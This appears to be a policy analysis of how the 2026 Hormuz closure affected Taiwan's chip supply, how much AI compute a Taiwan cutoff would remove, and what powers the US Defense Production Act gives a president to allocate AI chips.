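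Taiwan had 11 days' worth of gas in reserve, and the closure cut off only about a third of its supply. If every other delivery arrived on schedule and demand stayed the same, the reserve could have covered the gap for about a month, which was enough time to look for other cargoes.

Helium is harder to store. Chipmakers use it for cooling and leak detection, and nothing can replace it on a large scale. Liquid helium slowly boils off, so factories cannot keep large stocks on site and depend on regular deliveries, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan and South Korea Safeguard Semiconductor Supply Chains Amid US-Iranian Tensions*. Shipments that had left the Gulf before the war kept factories in Taiwan and South Korea supplied until early April.

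Sources disagree on how much helium was lost. The Global Taiwan Institute says the attacks on Ras Laffan cut off about 14% of the world's supply, while Simorre, citing QatarEnergy, gives 14% of Qatar's exports. Simorre's figure is better sourced, but it covers only the damage to the plant, not the helium that ships could not bring out. The institute also describes Taiwan's helium supply as diversified, which is hard to reconcile with customs data showing 86% coming from one country. Taiwan's advantage was recycling. TSMC had expanded its recycling equipment after earlier shortages. Recovery rates reach 80 to 90%, according to data Simorre obtained from a Taiwanese research institute, and a factory that recovers 80% of its helium has to buy only a fifth of what it uses.

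### What happened to chip output

Bloomberg reported in March that Taiwan would struggle to meet its needs for gas and helium unless the war ended quickly and the strait reopened, according to Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026). South Korean shares had just had their worst four-day fall since 2008.

TSMC expressed much less concern. On April 16 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company had suppliers in several regions and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect on its supply of helium and hydrogen. Daily Sabah (2026) reported that energy supplies were also sufficient for normal operations. TSMC had obvious reasons to reassure its investors, but later results were consistent with what Huang said.

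TSMC's revenue in the first quarter was $35.9 billion, 40.6% more than a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It rose to about $40.2 billion in the second quarter and $46.72 billion in the third, and the company forecasts more than $52 billion for the fourth (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises when TSMC charges more or sells a more expensive mix of chips. TSMC's own forecast is a better benchmark. In July, when it knew its prices and orders fairly well, TSMC (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 to $45.8 billion, and the result beat that forecast. Its most advanced lines were full, so a serious stoppage would probably have left revenue below that range. The closure did not slow TSMC's growth or, as far as one can tell, the supply of AI processors.

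Smaller firms had a harder time. Helium prices nearly doubled in some cases, and makers of cheaper, older chips often have no equipment to recycle the gas. In April Simorre found no factory shutdowns in Taiwan, but a local chip analyst described longer delivery times and shrinking margins at these companies. People in the industry told Simorre that if the disruption continued, chipmakers might serve their most profitable customers first and leave carmakers or makers of consumer electronics short. Some thought this could happen if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter of the year. It has now lasted beyond the third quarter, but it is unclear whether any such shortages have followed. They would have posed little risk to AI developers, because AI processors are among the most profitable chips.

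AI chips also need South Korean memory. South Korea's factories were more exposed to the helium shortage than Taiwan's. The South Korean factories use large quantities of helium and started recycling it later. Samsung and SK Hynix took emergency measures to save electricity, but the Global Taiwan Institute reports no halt in production there either.

### Where the replacements came from

CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, found other cargoes within weeks. It took deliveries from the United States and Australia, including some that Japanese and South Korean buyers had been expecting. Japan and South Korea reportedly agreed, partly because they wanted Taiwan to keep making chips, according to Simorre. By early April the government said it had secured gas for April and May and was finalizing June. It could keep buying a month or two ahead without knowing how long the closure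 would last.

CPC had to buy gas on the spot market, where prices had soared, and the economics ministry expected CPC's extra costs for gas and oil to reach about $6.5 billion by June or July. CPC raised the price of gas for power plants by almost 42% in April, but the government, which faced local elections in November, decided not to pass the increase on to electricity customers. In September the government put off the decision again, kept the tariff unchanged through December and said it would seek about $2.24 billion in public money (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*).

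This was in effect a large subsidy to everyone who uses electricity, including chipmakers. Most of a proposed $19.8 billion supplementary budget was also for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. TSMC's net profit in the third quarter alone exceeded that entire budget. Simorre questions whether it is fair for taxpayers to cover public utilities' losses on big industrial customers, and warns that these losses leave CPC and the power company Taipower less to spend on storage and a sturdier grid.

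American gas is the main long-term substitute. It made up about 10% of Taiwan's LNG imports in 2025. Officials gave a 2029 target of 15 to 20% in a written reply to Simorre, while Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin has said 25%. Taiwan has also signed preliminary agreements on an LNG project in Alaska, but that project is still years from delivering gas.

Taiwan's government said in March that it did not need more coal power, then asked in early April for a "temporary" increase at the Mailiao coal plant. It also began the process of restarting nuclear reactors, but CSIS expects none to return before 2028.

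Taiwanese chipmakers turned to the United States and Canada for helium. Air Liquide, a French company that supplies TSMC, planned to redirect helium from other regions and draw on underground storage in Europe. The head of Taiwan's chip industry association suggested a national helium reserve modeled on the one for oil.

Taiwan was still managing the problem months later. In June, CPC hoped that Qatari gas deliveries would resume in early September (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*), but the truce broke down a few weeks later. When the fighting spread to the Red Sea in July, the economics ministry brought forward its winter fuel planning, although domestic supply was stable (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

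### How far governments went

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all responded with money, and Washington also used an emergency law, the Defense Production Act (DPA). The table shows where their measures fall on the five-step scale.

| Government | Measures during the closure | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Replacement gas bought by state companies, frozen electricity prices, a request for more coal power | 2 |
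| South Korea | Emergency meetings, support for more than 1,600 companies, new sources of gas and materials | 2 |
| United States (energy, April) | DPA decisions to finance energy supply, including LNG | 2 |
| United States (weapons, June) | DPA used to increase supplies of weapons | 2 or 4 |

Taiwan's place at step 2 understates the government's control over energy, because the state already owns CPC and Taipower. Officials could decide where to buy gas, and who would bear the cost, without giving a private company any orders. A country with private importers might have needed emergency powers to do the same. Taipei also avoided asking the public to use less energy, unlike other Asian governments, according to CSIS. Energy is a bitterly partisan subject in Taiwan, and officials were keen to show that there was no shortage.

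South Korea's government was more active than Taiwan's in coordinating the response. If Seoul had ordered Samsung and SK Hynix to save electricity, that would count as step 4, but the Global Taiwan Institute describes no such order.

In April President Trump issued a series of Defense Production Act (DPA) decisions on energy. One declared natural gas pipelines, storage and LNG capacity essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). All relied on the part of the law that finances production, and none required a company to fill government orders first. They may have had little to do with Hormuz, since Trump had used the same part of the law for minerals in March 2025, and new LNG plants take too long to build to help with a shortage that began in March 2026.

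The weapons decision in June was more clearly linked to the war, which had depleted American stocks of munitions such as interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The table lists two possible steps because it is unclear whether Trump offered manufacturers money or gave the military's orders priority. Either way, the purpose was to replace munitions used in a war that the United States was fighting.

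No government appears to have rationed chips or given orders to an AI developer because of the closure. The accounts by Simorre, CSIS and the Global Taiwan Institute describe government responses in some detail and mention neither. They cover the second half of the year in less detail, but an order dividing up Nvidia's processors would have been hard to keep secret. The simplest explanation is that chips kept arriving, so governments had no reason to ration them. The closure shows that governments can stay at step 2 through a long threat to the materials chipmakers need, but not what they would do if the supply of chips stopped.

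### Beijing's offer

China tried to use the crisis to its advantage. Simorre quotes Beijing as saying that unification would bring "full interconnection" and solve Taiwan's shortages of electricity, gas and oil. CSIS describes this as an offer of energy security in return for sovereignty. CSIS also reports evidence that China was behind disinformation that said the Iran war would cause shortages and urged people in Taiwan to stockpile food, water and cash.

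The offer had little force in 2026, since Taiwan could buy gas from Australia and the United States instead. Such an offer would have more force in a quarantine, because China could cause the shortage as well as offer to end it. Beijing could let fuel tankers through as a reward for a political concession, such as accepting its customs rule, and stop them again later.

### Would the replacements arrive in a quarantine?

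The closure left Taiwan's ports open. CPC had to find gas and pay for it, but nobody blocked a tanker once it had sailed from Australia. In a quarantine of the whole island, that tanker would need China's approval to enter port. Money would help much less, because gas from every country would face the same inspection.

If all gas deliveries stopped, the reserve would last about 11 days, whereas it could have made up for the missing Qatari gas for about a month. Coal and renewables could still provide about half of Taiwan's usual electricity until the coal began to run out. A Taiwanese research institute cited by CSIS estimates that the island could last more than 40 days without imports by using all its energy stocks.

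Half the usual electricity is still more than five times what TSMC uses. Taiwan's government could probably keep TSMC's factories running for some weeks, but only by cutting power to other users, and TSMC's suppliers need electricity too. The government avoided such cuts in 2026 by buying more fuel. In July the economics ministry said Taiwan's chip supply was resilient, after Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an energy disruption there could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry's confidence was reasonable for a crisis in the Gulf, but it would be much less reasonable for a crisis around Taiwan.

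A milder quarantine would look more like Hormuz, because tankers with approved paperwork could still enter port and much would depend on their owners' willingness to send them. Oil flows through Hormuz had recovered to about 82% of their pre-war level by mid-October, even though attacks on ships continued. LNG tankers came back later, and damage to Qatar's plants cannot explain why none were visible in August. If owners of LNG tankers are generally this cautious, Taiwan could lose LNG, the fuel it stores least of, even while other ships keep coming. But fewer owners would stay away from Taiwan, because a customs inspection is far less frightening than a missile.

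Foreign help would also be harder to arrange. Japan and South Korea helped Taiwan in 2026 by giving up cargoes, but during a quarantine someone would have to find ships willing to enter Taiwanese ports, insure them and perhaps escort them. The US Navy began escorting merchant ships out of the Gulf on May 4, and Trump paused the operation two days later, citing progress in talks with Iran.

Governments avoided issuing emergency orders to chipmakers during the Hormuz closure mainly because they could buy replacements for the lost supplies. A strict quarantine would prevent this, first for Taiwan and then for its customers once the factories ran short of power.

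## What AI developers would lose, and why some expect the state to step in

A cutoff would leave AI developers with their installed compute but stop most of the growth their plans depend on. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Some months into a cutoff, OpenAI would have buildings and electricity but no new chips to put in them. It would then have to divide a nearly fixed stock of chips between serving customers and training new models.

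### How large the shortfall would be

The loss depends on G, the factor by which installed compute grows in a normal year; f, the share of new AI chips that still arrive during the cutoff; and d, the length of the cutoff in years, counted from the day the last goods in transit arrive.

Take installed compute on that day as 1. Without a crisis it would reach G^d, so new chips would have added G^d − 1. Only a share f of them arrive, which leaves developers with 1 + f(G^d − 1). As a fraction of what they would have had, the gap is:

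shortfall = (1 − f)(G^d − 1) / G^d

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it was on course to triple again over the next year (G = 3) but only a tenth of the expected new compute arrived (f = 0.1), developers would have about 22% less compute than expected after three months and 60% less after a year. Their compute would still grow by 20% over the year, but they had expected it to triple.

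Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The installed stock will grow at the same rate as these additions only if the trend continues for some time. Based on Epoch's figures for 2025, the trend would make the stock grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and a little more slowly after that. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. A G of 2.5 is therefore slightly low for now, but the error changes the results by only a few percentage points.

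| Yearly growth (G) | Share still arriving (f) | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.1 | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 18% | 33% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 15% | 28% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 30% |

By this calculation, a one-week quarantine would hardly matter. Even if it stopped every chip shipment, the shortfall would be less than 2%, and TSMC could ship the delayed chips the week after.

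Developers who mainly run AI agents would lose more. According to the same November entry, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, measured by an index that also accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips. If that pace would otherwise have continued, a year's cutoff with f = 0.1 would leave this capacity 70% below its expected level.

### How many chips would still arrive

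South Korean memory would still be available during a cutoff, so f depends on how many processors and how much advanced packaging developers could get from outside Taiwan.

The main source of AI processors outside Taiwan is TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that it makes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. Jones told the New York Times that this is 10 to 12% of TSMC's supply, according to SETN's December 2026 summary of the article. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* gives a similar output of up to 24,000 wafers a month, but puts it at 2.3% of the advanced wafers projected for 2026. The percentages differ mainly because they use different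 totals. A 2.3% share implies a total of more than a million wafers a month, so the Heritage figure must include many factories that make no AI processors. Jones's comparison with TSMC alone is closer to what AI developers buy.

Arizona's share is probably below even 10% for AI. Apple is taking more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and AMD has validated server processors there. The factory also can't make the newest designs, such as Nvidia's Rubin processor, which uses a 3-nanometer process. Taiwan should have capacity for 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month by the end of this year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026). TSMC plans volume production of 3-nanometer chips at its second Arizona factory in the second half of 2027. Taiwan should already be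 making 1.6-nanometer chips by then, SETN reports. Newer processes get more computing out of each wafer, so Arizona's share of new compute will stay below its share of wafers.

Packaging could reduce f further, because AI chips made in Arizona still go back to Taiwan to be packaged. The American company Amkor plans to start production at a packaging plant in Arizona in 2028, and TSMC plans to have its own there by 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). GeekRadar reports that TSMC's plant is in early construction.

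Intel may be able to help sooner. Its packaging method, EMIB, connects chips with small silicon bridges instead of the full-size silicon layer that TSMC's CoWoS places underneath them. In June, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) called EMIB the only credible second source, with CoWoS sold out through 2027. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its TPU processors in 2028, about as many as its partner Broadcom would ship in a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In November, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to using EMIB, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). Intel has begun initial production of the newest version, EMIB-T, and plans to increase volumes in 2027, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*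 (Kwon, 2026). Intel will also spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia.

Some of TSMC's excess packaging work may already be going to Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). Analysts base this partly on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor. About $1.3 billion worth reportedly went to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan fell below $3 billion. If memory shipments track packaging, Malaysia has roughly 30% of the two countries' combined total, a surprisingly large share. But that inference is speculative, and most of the processors would still come from Taiwan, so packaging in Penang would help during a cutoff only if processors were still available.

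Samsung and Intel could in principle make those processors, but Samsung's foundry business is far smaller than TSMC's. Shilov reports that about 70% of the chips from Intel's newest process now work, but the Microsoft deal covers Intel's own server processors and packaging. Moving an AI processor from TSMC to either company means redesigning it, which probably takes more than a year.

For American developers, f is therefore probably around 0.05 today, and it could be close to zero if Arizona's wafers had no packaging line to go to. By 2029, with 3-nanometer production and two packaging plants in Arizona, it could conceivably reach 0.2 or 0.3. These are rough guesses, but small errors in f have little effect on the shortfall. For a one-year cutoff with G = 2.5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 lowers the shortfall only from 60% to 54%. The length of the cutoff matters much more, and so does the kind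 of operation, because a mild quarantine could let half or more of the chips through.

### What the formula omits

The count begins only when the last goods in transit have arrived, and those goods are a large buffer. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of only about 16 million was running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If sales had stopped then, running compute could still have grown by a quarter, or even two-thirds, as the remaining chips were installed. The buffer might be smaller, since Nvidia sometimes counts a chip as sold when it reaches a server maker. Many server makers are Taiwanese, and a cutoff could trap those chips on the island too. The cloud company CoreWeave has also cut its installation time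 from about three months to weeks, which leaves fewer chips waiting to be installed.

Chip failures would reduce the stock of working chips. AI chips generally last several years, and the loss of old ones barely matters while the stock is growing fast, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. It matters more once the stock stops growing. If 5% of chips failed each year and f were 0.05, failures would cancel out most of the new supply.

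Gains in efficiency would soften the loss. Engineers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware, so developers could still improve their models without new chips. But most of those gains would have come without a crisis too, so developers would still fall short of where they had expected to be. A cutoff might speed up these gains, since engineers who can't get more chips have more reason to use the existing ones well.

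The formula also treats all developers as one. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, so a cutoff would put it further behind its own plans. But it could rent chips from others. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other work. A developer with enough money could keep growing for a while by outbidding those users for chips.

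### Why a government might pool what is left

The case for state control starts from the scarcity of chips during a cutoff. In a normal year an AI developer can more than double its compute without taking anyone else's, but when the total stock is fixed, it can grow only by getting chips that somebody else is using. Each chip then becomes more valuable to its owner and to a government that regards AI as a source of military or economic power.

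Dividing the stock of chips among rival companies then begins to look wasteful, because they train similar models in secret and repeat one another's experiments. A government can accept this duplication for the sake of competition while chips are plentiful, but once they are scarce, officials who fear that another country will catch up may prefer one large project to five smaller ones.

Pooling could give such a project much more compute without any new chips. If a developer's share of the world's compute rose from 20% to 50%, it would have 2.5 times as much, equal to a year of growth at the current rate. This gain would happen only once, because after the state has pooled the existing stock, there is little left to take.

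The best-known prediction of a government takeover is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essays said Washington would start some form of government project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected officials to step in because of what the models could do and because startups could not protect them from Chinese spies. The prediction did not depend on a chip shortage. Aschenbrenner considered making chips in the United States less important than building data centers there, and compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits. On that view, a cutoff of Taiwanese chips would be serious, but the most valuable assets would already be in the United States.

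*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the government pooling companies' compute. In the ending where the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, slows down for safety, the president uses the Defense Production Act to protect the American lead over China. The order effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Whether the act would allow such an order is a separate legal question.

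Elsewhere in the scenario, a chip shortage caused by American export controls does lead China to pool its AI resources. Beijing merges its leading AI researchers into one collective and sends most new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. This is closer to what a Taiwan cutoff might do to the United States, although China's government already has far more control over its companies than Washington has over American ones.

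Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts don't cover what governments will do, but a president who believed them would think a six-month cutoff in 2027 far more important than one in 2022, because those months might decide who leads in AI.

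Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that possession of advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power, and they compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age. They also identify Taiwan as a supply risk. To reduce that risk, they propose investing in American chip factories, which is step 2 on the scale of government control.

Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence also gives a government a reason not to pool its country's chips. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI, by cyberattack or even by striking data centers. A government that gathered the chips into one project during a standoff over Taiwan would look very much like it was making such an attempt, and would give its rivals fewer targets to hit.

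None of these works argues that a cutoff of Taiwanese chips would lead Washington to take control of AI developers. That conclusion comes from combining Aschenbrenner's expectation that the state will intervene, the *AI 2027* method and the view of chips as national power. Each part is plausible, but the combination is more speculative.

### The replies

Existing compute may be more than enough for defense. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to customs records summarized in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is around 14 million. At the end of 2024, all of OpenAI, including the chatbot it offered to hundreds of millions of people, ran on about 400,000 H100-equivalents. An AI service of that size would use less than 3% of the American total, and the Pentagon could probably get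 one with an ordinary contract.

This reply works if "defense needs" means running models for intelligence analysis, logistics or cyber operations. It fails if officials consider the lead in AI to be the defense need, because then no amount of compute is enough while a rival is still gaining. Their decision would therefore depend more on how important they think that lead is than on the size of the shortage.

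Another objection is that markets already move chips to whoever will pay most for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in the price of renting AI chips this year. It estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace the market might concentrate compute in a few companies without any government order. A cutoff would raise rents further and push out users who earn less from each chip.

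In an emergency, though, prices can't always direct compute where a government wants it. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and either might refuse to rent to a competitor at any price. Long contracts also tie up many chips. And the highest bidder may not be the user a government cares about most, since an advertising company can pay more than a university laboratory studying vaccines. Officials could subsidize the laboratory by buying compute for it, or give its work priority, without taking over a developer.

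The third common reply is that the state might lack the skilled people it needs. Only a few thousand people know how to train the most capable models, and most work for companies that pay far more than a government can. If officials took over a developer and its researchers left, the state would own many chips but have little of the knowledge needed to use them. But this is mainly an argument against step 5. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by leaving OpenBrain to run the pooled compute, and Aschenbrenner also expected companies to do much of the work. Officials would still have to choose the company and might choose badly.

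The hardware would also be hard to combine. Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software and sit in data centers hundreds of miles apart. Transferring ownership would not make them work as one machine, so OpenBrain's 2.5-fold gain would probably be smaller in practice. Assigning whole data centers to particular jobs would be simpler. Anthropic did something similar when it rented Colossus 1, a deal that needed no government order.

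These replies make a full takeover look like a poor response to a cutoff of a few months. They are less convincing against a narrower order, such as one reserving part of the cloud companies' capacity for government work.

### Would Beijing cut off chips to slow American AI?

Most scenarios assume that China acts for political reasons and that the chip shortage is a side effect. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) considers whether the shortage could be one of China's aims. Analysts have long called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China would hurt itself by disrupting it. American export controls have weakened that protection by denying China the best chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a breakthrough they couldn't match, they could hurt it by stopping Taiwan's exports, which it still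 receives.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. As factories and packaging plants open in Arizona, a cutoff would do less damage, which would give Beijing a stronger incentive to act early.

They attach several caveats. They expect political considerations to outweigh AI in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its military. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi Jinping expects superhuman AI soon, or at all. Beijing may think American excitement about AI is overblown and prefer to use existing AI in robotics and other industries.

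The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and that the AI race has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. It points to a proposal that would stop Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made by TSMC or other foreign foundries. The council reasons that China would not be separating its AI industry from those factories if it hoped to seize them.

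That is good evidence against a plan to capture TSMC, but not against a plan to deny its chips to the United States. A cutoff would hurt China less if Chinese companies stopped using TSMC. But the proposal doesn't establish what Beijing intends, because any country facing export controls would want suppliers it can rely on.

A better reason to doubt that China would use a quarantine to slow American AI is that a short interruption would have little effect. Losing a week of shipments would reduce American compute by less than 2%, and goods in transit would hide even that. To slow American AI substantially, China would need to keep most chips from leaving Taiwan for six months or more, which would mean giving up the easy exit that makes a quarantine attractive. Slowing American AI is a more plausible motive for a long blockade, which carries a much higher risk of war.

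A cutoff could also lead the United States to combine its compute in one national project, which is the result Beijing feared. American officials would have a stronger case for doing so if they concluded that China was trying to slow their AI than if the shortage looked like a side effect of a customs dispute.

### What Chinese developers would lose

China would lose compute too, though probably a smaller share of its expected growth. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Some of the chips it doesn't make come from TSMC, through legal sales of foreign processors or smuggling. A cutoff would stop both. It would also limit the growth of foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

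Chinese developers would still get domestic chips, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that these were weaker and harder to make in quantity because American rules also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The United States would therefore keep a large lead in compute even after a long cutoff. Based on the shares since 2022, it starts with about seven times as much compute as China. Suppose both countries' compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, but American developers received only 5% of their expected new chips and Chinese developers received half of theirs. The United States would then have a little over four times as much compute as China, or about three times as much if China somehow received every chip it had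 expected.

Compute is only part of the competition, however. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the chips, and the gap appears to have narrowed since May 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A threefold hardware advantage would not much reassure an official in Washington who was watching that gap, especially if the advantage had been sevenfold a year earlier.

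## What the Defense Production Act would let a president order

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the most likely legal basis in the United States for an order reserving part of the cloud companies' capacity for government work. Congress passed it in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". Three of its seven original titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers financing, and Title VII contains most of the other provisions, including those on agreements among competing companies.

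### Orders, money and agreements

Federal agencies routinely place priority orders, also called rated orders, under Title I. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, cites an official count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about a thousand a day. The Pentagon uses two ratings, DO and the more urgent DX. A supplier has to move a DO order ahead of commercial work only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date, according to NDIA's *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, a guide from a defense trade association.

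On a strict reading, the United States is at step 4 of the scale every working day for goods such as armored vehicles. A rated order for AI servers would attract little notice unless it was big enough to delay deliveries AI developers were counting on.

Allocation is much rarer. The Commerce Department's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve goods or capacity for future rated orders. A directive requires a company to take or stop a particular action, such as diverting a factory from one product to another. An allotment limits how much of a resource may be used for a given purpose. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used its allocation power to keep masks, respirators and medical gloves from leaving the country.

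Title III, which belongs at step 2, provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Recent presidents have used it for munitions, mines and clean energy. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump's five energy decisions of April 20, 2026 waived the usual conditions for this kind of help, according to Columbia Law School's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid and Fossil Fuels*. In October the administration turned to the same funding to raise fuel output, though experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law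 a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In a chip cutoff, the money might speed up a packaging plant, but it could not produce chips within the few weeks or months a quarantine might last.

Title VII lets competing companies coordinate. The government must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The companies then draw up a voluntary agreement under official supervision, and those that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. In a cutoff, Nvidia, the cloud companies and the AI developers could use such an agreement to compare inventories and decide whose need was most urgent, which would be step 3.

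Trump used that exact wording in a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. So the June decision on weapons supplies probably concerned agreements among manufacturers, which would put it at step 3 rather than step 2 or 4.

Title VII also lets the government demand information from companies, the only power in the act that a president is known to have used on AI developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, their safety test results, and the measures protecting the model from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location. The order did not tell anyone what to build or whom to serve, so it too was step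 3. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a cutoff, the same power could give officials their first full list of who holds which chips.

### The two findings

Title I limits rationing among civilians. Before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find two things, set out in section 101 of the act, which GovInfo, the government's archive of laws, reproduces:

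1. The material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without dislocating the civilian market so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

A president probably needs to make these findings only to control civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which divides the act's powers among cabinet departments, ties the findings only to such control, and no president could have made them for a thousand rated orders a day.

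A president could make the finding of scarcity once a cutoff had noticeably reduced the supply of compute, but an order in the first days of a quarantine would depend on a forecast of scarcity. The shortfall would be tiny after a week and would reach about a fifth only after three months.

The finding about defense needs is harder to justify, because the United States already has so much compute that the Pentagon could probably get what it needs with a few rated orders. If those orders don't disrupt the market, the president has no grounds to control the market too. The finding is easier to justify if officials count a lead over China in AI as a defense need.

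Courts tend to defer to presidents on national security findings, so even a weak finding might survive for as long as a crisis lasted. A president can also make the findings quickly. In March 2020, five days after proclaiming a national emergency over COVID-19, Trump declared that medical supplies such as protective equipment and ventilators met both conditions.

### An order to allocate AI chips

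Suppose a full quarantine has lasted six weeks, gas tankers are staying away from Taiwan, and TSMC has cut production for lack of power. The Pentagon could act first. The 2012 order allows priority ratings only for programs that a cabinet secretary has approved in writing as promoting national defense. For military programs, the secretary of defense gives that approval. Commerce has already authorized the Pentagon to rate its own purchases of industrial goods. If the program qualified for a DX rating, the Pentagon could put one on an order for AI servers without a new presidential signature or either of the two findings. The supplier would then have to fill that order before Microsoft's or Meta's.

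Dividing the remaining chips among civilian users would take more signatures:

1. The secretary of commerce makes the two findings. Chips belong to Commerce because the 2012 order gives it every material, service and facility that it does not assign to another department.
2. The findings go through the president's national security and homeland security advisers to the president, who has to approve them.
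3. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, issues the set-asides, directives or allotments.
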